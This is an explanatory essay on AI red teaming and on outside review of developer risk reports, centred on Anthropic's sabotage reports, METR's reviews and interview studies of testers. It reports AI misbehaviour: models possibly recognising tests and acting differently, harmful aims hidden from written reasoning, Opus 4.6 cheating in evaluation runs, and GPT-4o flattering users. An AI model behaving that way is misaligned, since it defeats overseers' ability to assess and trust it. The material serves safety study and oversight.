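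The team also does some of the work of a findings team by deliberately training models with dangerous faults. Its leader compares these models to the mice that medical researchers study. An argument that a model is safe is weak if it would also apply to one of these faulty models. Most challenge teams have no comparable way to show that an argument fails. The leader adds that the faulty models could provide concrete evidence for a pause if nobody can make a good safety case for a powerful system.

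### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic's first risk report covered Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues presented the report and two reviews of it on 28 October. The report assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible.

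The exercise was practice for a future obligation. Anthropic's policy required an argument of this kind only for models above a capability threshold, and the company had determined that Opus 4 was below it. Anthropic (2025) therefore describes the report as "not currently load-bearing" under the policy. A damning review could not have stopped the launch, because customers had already been using the model for five months when the report came out, though it might have led Anthropic to withdraw the model.

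Bowman's group originally planned three separate arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that Anthropic would catch it if it tried. None was strong enough alone. Bowman says current models could already do a fair amount of harm without monitoring. The group could not rule out rare lapses in behaviour, and Anthropic did not have all the monitoring it would need.

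The group instead listed nine routes by which a model's actions might lead to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or with government decisions, and argued that the risk from each was low. This took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people, often to find out who would notice a particular kind of misbehaviour and how quickly they would respond. Writing down the argument also exposed a weakness in the safeguards, a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the routes.

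The outside reviewer was METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do on their own and that, according to Bowman, has no financial relationship with Anthropic. It received an unredacted draft on 20 August and gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The case for low risk relied partly on this written reasoning, and such pressure can make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

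Anthropic revised parts of the report as a result. Bowman and colleagues say that the whole exercise also supported changes in how the company trains its models, intended to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor. This is the best evidence that the reviews affected more than the report, although "supported" does not make clear how much Anthropic would have changed anyway.

METR still had three significant objections to the final version. It thought Opus 4 might have harmful aims that did not appear in its written reasoning, and might recognise some tests and behave differently in them. Both possibilities weakened the evidence that the model behaved well. METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

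METR raised a smaller objection that required no new experiment. Anthropic had argued that the model's vulnerability to users' tricks was a sign of its limited abilities. METR replied that this vulnerability was barely any evidence of whether the model could reliably carry out a complicated task.

According to Bowman, the internal team disagreed with some of the report's framing. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every concern in the two reviews. They believed that more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. By then they had already made substantial changes. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. The drop is only a rough measure of the improvement, since some of the final issues were new.

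According to Anthropic, the edits to the report after 20 August mostly clarified the existing situation and did not add safeguards. The reviewers therefore improved the report's argument, but their work apparently did not strengthen the protections for Opus 4 itself.

Both sets of reviewers agreed that the risk was very low, but nobody gave a number, so they may have meant different probabilities. Anthropic explained that its staff did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as a delay, then under the admiral's rule from the patrol ship case, the company should release the model only if the probability of catastrophe is below one in 10,000. A reviewer who takes "very low" to mean one in 1,000 and a developer who takes it to mean one in 100,000 could agree that the risk is very low and still disagree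 about whether to release the model.

### Claude Opus 4.6

By the end of 2025, Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its models were below the threshold. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that this required more subjective judgments than the company would like. The company therefore promised sabotage reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The first, on Opus 4.6, appeared on 10 February 2026, shortly after the model's launch.

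METR began its review the next day and sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report by 3 March, and on 12 March METR published separate reviews of the original and revised texts (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised text, agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also raises two major objections.

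The first concerned Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. METR thought that Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial situations, and it pointed to misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In its own measurements of how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It had not checked the two models in identical ways, which may partly explain the difference. METR supported its challenge with findings, much as the Stress-Testing Team can with its deliberately faulty models.

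The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the report, none of them believed that the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had originally said this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

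The five may have misunderstood the question. But a company that contacts only the people who gave the worrying answer will tend to correct only the errors that overstate the risk. A fairer check would also have asked some of the other 11 whether they were sure.

Anthropic's revision resolved two significant issues and six minor ones that METR had raised. METR had objected that Anthropic traced dangerous goals mainly to one stage of training and neglected the others. After the revision, METR went from mostly agreeing to agreeing that the company's methods were unlikely to produce such goals. Both of METR's major objections remained, and it was still uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

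METR was more confident in its overall verdict because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but it did not exist at launch, so METR would have had a weaker basis for agreeing if it had reviewed the same report before the release.

### An inadequate argument for a conclusion METR shared

METR was more critical of another report. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required regular risk reports covering all its publicly deployed models. One section of the first report argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim.

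Much of the evidence came from another staff survey, which METR considered too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument focused on full automation and overlooked the danger that a model might greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all the work.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of what people had learned since the release, including the results of METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR's separate *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make and kept the main objection.

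By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February report nor METR's reviews covered. In a separate risk report for that model, Anthropic says that its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and considers whether such a model could tamper with safety research from inside the company. This kind of risk begins when employees start to use a model, which may be long before customers do. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier ones. Staff could therefore use the model for weeks before outsiders had a published analysis to dispute.

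### Changes to the reports and changes to the decisions

The table compares METR's three reviews. On the six-step scale, each of the releases belongs at step 6, where nothing changed.

| Subject of the review | Timing | METR's verdict | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 | Five months after launch | Risk very low, with doubts about parts of the argument | Revised text, and support for changes in later training |
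| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Weeks after launch | Risk very low, with two major objections | Revised text |
| Section on automated research, February 2026 | About three months after launch | Risk very low, but not on the report's evidence | METR expected a revised text |

These grades don't count against the reviewers, who had no reason to ask for a withdrawal because they agreed that the risk was very low. As with the bin Laden review, part of the value of asking them was that they might have disagreed.

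There is little evidence of what would happen if reviewers disputed a developer's risk assessment. An executive can easily welcome a critic who agrees with the decision and wants a better argument for it. A review that called the risk unacceptable a week before a planned launch would test the arrangement much harder, and none of METR's three reviews did that.

A flawed argument can cause problems later even if its conclusion is correct now. If a staff survey does not reliably detect dangerous abilities, its results will be just as reassuring for a model that has them. METR's criticism is most valuable if Anthropic replaces the survey before it develops such a model. To show that the reviews had this effect, Anthropic could publish which evidence it stopped relying on and which decisions it changed as a result.

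It is also hard for outsiders to know why a developer decided not to release a model. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers an unreleased system called Model 2. thezvi notes that it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work or considered it too dangerous to release, among other possibilities. Outsiders can't tell whether critics inside the company influenced the choice.

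### A case for danger

In all these exercises, Anthropic wrote the argument and the critics responded to it. A red team could instead write its own case that the model is dangerous, describing one way the model might cause a catastrophe, the evidence that it could, and the safeguards that would have to fail. The developer would then have to rebut that case.

The February 2026 report illustrates why the order might matter. Because Anthropic had framed the question mainly as one of full automation, METR raised the danger of faster but incomplete automation as a gap in Anthropic's argument. If METR had gone first, it could have opened with that danger, and Anthropic would have needed evidence about how much its models were already speeding up research. Similarly, in the 2025 pilot, METR thought Anthropic had concentrated on how a model might spoil particular experiments and paid too little attention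 to how it might steer researchers towards the wrong questions.

Somebody can imagine a catastrophe for any model, and no developer can prove them all impossible. Reviewers who write a danger case would therefore have to estimate how likely their scenario is and say what observation would refute it. Otherwise their case would be no more informative than the objections of a critic who always objects.

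Writing a danger case would also require a lot of access. Bowman's group took six months to find out how Anthropic's own safeguards worked. METR could review the result in about ten weeks because someone else had collected most of the facts. The Stress-Testing Team would be better placed than an outsider to write a danger case, but it is more likely to share the company's assumptions. One compromise would be to have outsiders choose the scenario and employees help them investigate it.

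People who must argue for danger every time may lose their readers' attention, as Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit did. Anyone writing a danger case could guard against this by separately stating what they believe. METR already makes this distinction in its reviews, where it has called an argument weak and, a few lines later, said that it did not think the model was dangerous.

### Who can require a review

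Anthropic's policy gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, some power over these reviews. The Trust elects some of the company's directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers. The July version keeps both powers. The company must carry out any review the Trust requests, but the review may be public or private.

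Without such a request, Anthropic has to obtain a full outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls this a very high bar. A report on a somewhat weaker model could be heavily redacted without triggering the requirement, but the Trust could still ask for a review.

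The timing is less favourable to reviewers, because a formal outside review can currently arrive after the decision it concerns. Executives approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic sends it to reviewers within a week of giving it to those two bodies. The company then asks for public comments within 30 days. It usually seeks some informal outside feedback earlier, and it hopes eventually to complete the full review before the board and the Trust consider the report. The policy also schedules regular reports every three to six months rather than for each launch.

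Outside reviewers have no veto, and the procedures for risk reports don't require Anthropic to answer their objections in writing. The board and the Trust have something close to a veto when Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from rivals' models, because both bodies must then approve the risk report. But the Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two people whose decision would need approval, and also makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. The officer could therefore have a say in whether the approval is required.

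Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further than its rules for itself. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. A body with that authority could stop releases but, like any red team with a veto, might stop too many.

### Redactions and control of the text

METR found the redactions in both sabotage reports largely reasonable. The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside, and it suggested a more accurate label for another. None of the redacted text had much influence on METR's conclusions.

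The developer's private answers to reviewers are a bigger obstacle for the public. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about Opus 4.6 and dropped or downgraded some objections because of replies that do not appear in the report. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of those replies, and METR had to trust some of what Anthropic told it. During the 2025 pilot, METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into one model than another. It had permission to interview employees to check Anthropic's answers, but by the time it wrote its review it had managed to speak to only one, whose account was consistent with the company's.

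Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. In the pilot, Anthropic checked the review for confidential information and made no changes. For Opus 4.6, it had a general right to veto publication, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. METR wants to limit such checks to redactions in future. Under the July 2026 policy, reviewers must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish, including any complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This removes the strongest reason to suspect a friendly review, as long as the company also invites its harsher critics. To encourage that, the policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic or whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with companies like it.

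### Reviewers inside the company, and earlier reviews

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies, and in November OpenAI reached an agreement with four outside groups. Embedding could address some of the problems METR encountered. An evaluator who works in the building can ask an engineer a question the day it comes up, check the answer against the company's records and hear about a planned launch before it happens.

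Such an evaluator could also become less independent, because she would see the same colleagues every day and the company would control her access to the building. The Defense Science Board's trade-off between knowledge and independence applies to her more strongly than to METR, which worked from outside. Much therefore depends on who chooses the evaluators, whether they can publish without permission, and whether their objections reach the decision-makers before a launch. Embedding does not give evaluators a veto. It is also too early to judge the pledges by whether embedded evaluators have helped to change a release.

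In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to make safety cases before they continue advanced training. This would move disputes about risk even earlier, which would suit a challenge team well because it could dispute the plan for a training run before the company had spent most of the money.

The time needed for review would be a problem. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report took 29 days from start to publication, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have a Critical cyber capability. A company that trains and updates models continuously could not wait a month at every stage. It would probably need one argument covering a series of training runs, with reviewers examining only what had changed, and a rule for when a change was large enough to require a new argument.

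Reviewers of a training run would also have less evidence. METR was reassured about Opus 4.6 partly by weeks of uneventful public use and, in its May review, by tests it had run since the release. Reviewers have no such record halfway through training, and the finished model may behave differently from the one they tested. Bowman notes that in other industries a safety case usually draws on decades of experience with how often things fail. An AI developer that writes a safety case before training ends will have to rely more on assumptions, which gives a challenge team more to dispute and makes it harder for either side to prove its point.

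## What red teamers say in interviews and field studies

Risk reports show what evidence a company relied on, but they rarely record how a manager reacted when a tester brought bad news. Researchers have interviewed testers about this, but nearly all of the interviewees do the work of a findings team, so the interviews offer little direct evidence about challenge teams in AI companies.

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or close to the red teaming of generative AI. Five were university researchers and five were red teamers inside technology companies. Three were engineers who also did red teaming, and two worked for firms that other companies hire to attack their systems. The others were a product manager and an outside expert on crisis management. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and asked them for further contacts. They used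 the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

The interviewees were 26 years old on average, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Many had therefore probably seen few products go from first test to launch. Junior testers may also never learn why a director rejected a finding. Red teaming tended to start late, with eleven interviewees saying it began after developers had built the software and four saying it began just before public release.

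Ren and colleagues use three terms for what weakens red teaming. Organisational inertia means that a team finds few risks because its working conditions discourage a thorough search. Organisational resistance means that the team finds a serious flaw but people with power oppose or delay the change it requires. Under "organisational mediocracy", the company agrees to act but deals only with the worst cases, often doing just enough to keep a regulator away. An outsider who sees a short list of weaknesses can't tell whether the system is safe or inertia limited the search.

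### Problems that never become findings

A crisis management expert tested a chatbot that a government body was developing. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce them. At a social media company, each member of a four-person team checked AI-written comments for a different set of banned keywords, and the team discussed only those keywords. Both tests could miss dangerous medical advice that contained none of the listed words.

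A manager also told the expert's team to avoid published attacks, assuming the engineers would have fixed those weaknesses. Leaving that assumption untested is risky, because GAO's auditors found weapon programmes that had not fixed known weaknesses. Working closely with the developers can also narrow the search. One university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults where its defenders expect them.

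The choice of test prompts also limits what red teamers find. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who create, adapt or evaluate red-teaming prompt sets. They concluded that how these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the setting, the type of interaction and the particular user. For example, a set of single questions will miss harm that develops over a long conversation. The interviews covered how people make and use the prompts, so they provide little evidence about what managers did with the scores.

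Testers may also withhold problems from the developer. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public events. Developers usually make the red teamers they hire sign non-disclosure agreements so that they can share unfinished models safely. But some of those red teamers wanted to be free to write or speak publicly about a safety issue later, so they often decided not to raise it with the company in case doing so brought it under the agreement.

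A developer in this position misses a warning without knowing it existed. No audit of repairs would detect this, because the tester never filed a finding. Singh and colleagues don't count how often this happened, so it may be rare or common.

### Findings that managers received

The most detailed account of resistance in Ren and colleagues' interviews came from a contractor who tested weather prediction software. His team made the system generate false reports of weather disasters and added entertaining details. At first, the leaders who saw the reports thought they might work as social media promotion. The team also got into the system behind the AI and paused the sensors connected to it. Eventually the leaders, whom he described as furious, ordered the team to stop the attacks. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it.

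The leaders may have had a good reason to stop the test, because pausing weather sensors could hide a real storm from anyone relying on them. But stopping the attacks did not remove the flaw. The contractor's published account doesn't cover whether the software launched or whether engineers later redesigned it, so the case can't be placed on the six-step scale.

Another contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. In one government project he described, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. If testers learn that their boss wants the blue team to win, they may try less hard next time and so report fewer problems.

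One engineer's red team tested an app for trying on make-up and clothes by simulating crowds of users and poor connections. At first the results fell short of what Apple required to carry the app in its store, which put the team under a lot of pressure. She mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Apple's requirement helped the red team because nobody inside the company could waive it. She did not say whether the launch was late.

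The clearest example of mediocracy comes from a red teamer at an online retailer. She said her company put shareholders first because violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single it out. On AI safety, she said, it would "aim to be the second least" compliant company. Such a company can have a capable red team and a working repair list and still leave most of the risk in place.

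Some problems did lead to action. An engineer on an AI therapy product said his team contacted testers who showed signs of distress and arranged for a counsellor. The team also shortened the psychological questionnaires because users were impatient with long ones. These changes probably met little opposition because they threatened neither the launch nor the product's design. The engineer also did the red teaming himself, so he had less need to persuade another department. Ren and colleagues found that several organisations combined attack and defence in this way. This may speed up repairs, but it also makes the red team less independent.

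Ren and colleagues say resistance arises because money has already been spent by the time testing begins, and because findings challenge earlier decisions and the people who made them. The contractors' stories fit this explanation, but they come from people whose work had been rejected, and there is no account from the leaders who gave the orders.

### What the public learns about follow-up

Published reports of red teaming can also show what happened to findings. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises on systems that included GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Every exercise revealed problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers proposed or made repairs instead, often without giving details. Because there was no standard for reporting improvements, Feffer and colleagues often could not tell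 whether a developer had dealt with the risks adequately.

The six reports also left out much that readers need to judge the testing. Only three gave specific examples of harmful behaviour, though one of these came with a full set of 38,961 attacks. None gave the full cost of the testing. Experts worked on two of the models for six or seven months before release, while crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to choose harms that were easy to produce.

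Feffer and colleagues searched public reports and news stories, which biases their sample towards models that reached the public. They would probably have missed any model that a company quietly dropped after red teaming. Their result also dates from 2024, before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although their complaint about reporting applies to that decision too.

Feffer and colleagues suggest that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because doing so would conflict with their interests, while outside teams might recommend it but can't enforce it. Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 is consistent with their point about outside teams. They think a team with both internal and outside members could help if the developer also had to disclose the team's recommendations and how it responded to them.

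A public red-teaming event can attract attention without settling who must act on its findings. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON, a computer security conference in the United States. Data & Society's researchers attended, and *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, describes the results. Participants had 50 minutes to attempt any of 21 challenges, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number. That challenge drew over 2,000 submissions, more than 1,000 of them successful. Across all challenges, judges accepted about half of the submissions as demonstrating a weakness.

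These figures show that the weaknesses were easy to find, but not how many separate faults there were or how many the developers repaired. Because the organisers had set the challenges in advance, some participants thought the event did not count as red teaming.

Friedler and colleagues warn against using red teaming as a "seal of approval", and argue that finding weaknesses isn't useful unless an organisation has a plan and resources for dealing with them. Their advice is based on fieldwork, but they don't document a company that staged an exercise for appearances. The retail employee's remark is closer to an admission, but it is about doing the minimum. Neither source shows how common red teaming for show is.

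### What practitioners and researchers ask for

Ren and colleagues want red teaming throughout development, so that teams can act on findings before changes become expensive. Most of the practitioners in Singh and colleagues' study preferred to do it shortly before launch, after other tests had finished. One, Pravin (most names in the study are pseudonyms), said that by then everyone knows how the product will be used. Jasmine, who worked on AI safety at a company, said her team red-teamed only major releases because full exercises for small updates would cost too much and slow down experiments. But modest updates can also go badly wrong, as in April 2025, when one made GPT-4o flatter its users.

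The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Pravin's reasons apply to a findings team, while the case for starting early applies mainly to a challenge team. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends starting when somebody first proposes a system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Testing the system with prompts can't answer that question, and nobody will welcome it a week before launch.

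Will, another of Singh and colleagues' interviewees, complained that much AI red teaming consists of routine checks that developers should have made earlier. He said red teams exist to find what an organisation hasn't considered. Others in the field disagreed about who could do this. Some wanted people with more varied lives and cultures, while Zhì, an expert on AI governance, objected that developers were using testers without proper training. A findings team can need both varied backgrounds and training in testing, since a doctor may recognise dangerous advice but not know how to get a model to give it.

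Researchers ask for a named owner more often than testers do. Feffer and colleagues list questions to answer for any exercise, including who will carry out the repairs and how that person will be held accountable. Friedler and colleagues want the staff and authority in place before the test starts. The Navy's difficulty in finding anyone responsible for weaknesses at its bases supports their view. A named owner suits findings teams best, because an engineer can be made responsible for a repair. A challenge team's argument, such as that the night watch is overstretched, may have no single repair, so the team needs a named person who must answer it.

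Red teamers in both designs need protection, but against different threats. Outside researchers have asked developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test models in good faith without permission. This would help an independent findings team, but not an employee whose boss wants the blue team to win and who needs a way to report to somebody else. Philip, a policy expert in Singh and colleagues' study, suggested paying testers partly from public or charitable funds, which would reduce their dependence on the developer. A challenge team probably needs protection most, because it often can't repeat a demonstration when a superior disputes its judgment, though having a demonstration did not protect the weather contractors.

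| Request | Who makes it | Design it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Start early in development | Ren and colleagues | Mostly challenge teams |
| Test the nearly finished product | Most practitioners in Singh and colleagues' study | Findings teams |
| Name who will repair each weakness | Feffer and colleagues | Findings teams, while challenge teams need a named respondent |
| Set aside staff and money for repairs | Friedler and colleagues | Findings teams |
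| Pay testers from independent funds | Philip | Both |
| Better automated tools | Red teamers in Ren and colleagues' study | Findings teams |

In Ren and colleagues' main round of interviews, 11 of the 15 people had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on those available. Working conditions may matter as much as tools. Testers spend hours looking at violent or pornographic output, and one said that employees had to take care of their own mental health. According to the retail employee, managers gradually moved the pornographic material to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. A team that wears people out will struggle to keep them long enough for them to learn how the company makes decisions.

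### The missing decision-makers

Most of the testimony about decisions in these studies comes from people who didn't make them. The only product manager in Ren and colleagues' sample spoke about misleading answers to schoolchildren, and the published excerpts don't include him explaining why he overruled a red team. A director might have told the weather story differently, because she knew about a later redesign or had judged that the attack needed access no outsider would have.

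The samples are also small, and recruiting through personal contacts can bring in people with the same complaints. The interviews that Singh and colleagues quote took place in 2023, before developers had much experience delaying models because of test results. The share of interviewees who describe pressure therefore can't be used as a rate for the industry.

Surveys can reach more people than interviews or field studies, but they may measure only what respondents approve of. In a 2023 survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98 per cent of respondents from leading AI laboratories and related fields agreed that developers should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. It is much easier to agree with that statement than to act on a red team's report.

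There seems to be no comparably detailed recent interview study of military organisations. Gerber's account of Central Command comes from one former red teamer, and GAO's interviews were more about weapons and their tests than about how testers were treated. As with the Chinese directors, there is no account from the planners who set aside her team's alternatives.

Researchers could fill part of this gap by sampling findings instead of people. They could pick ten serious findings from an organisation's files, each dated before a planned release, and separately ask the tester and the responsible official what happened to each. The two might still disagree about why the release went ahead, but the dates would show whether the official had the finding when she decided.
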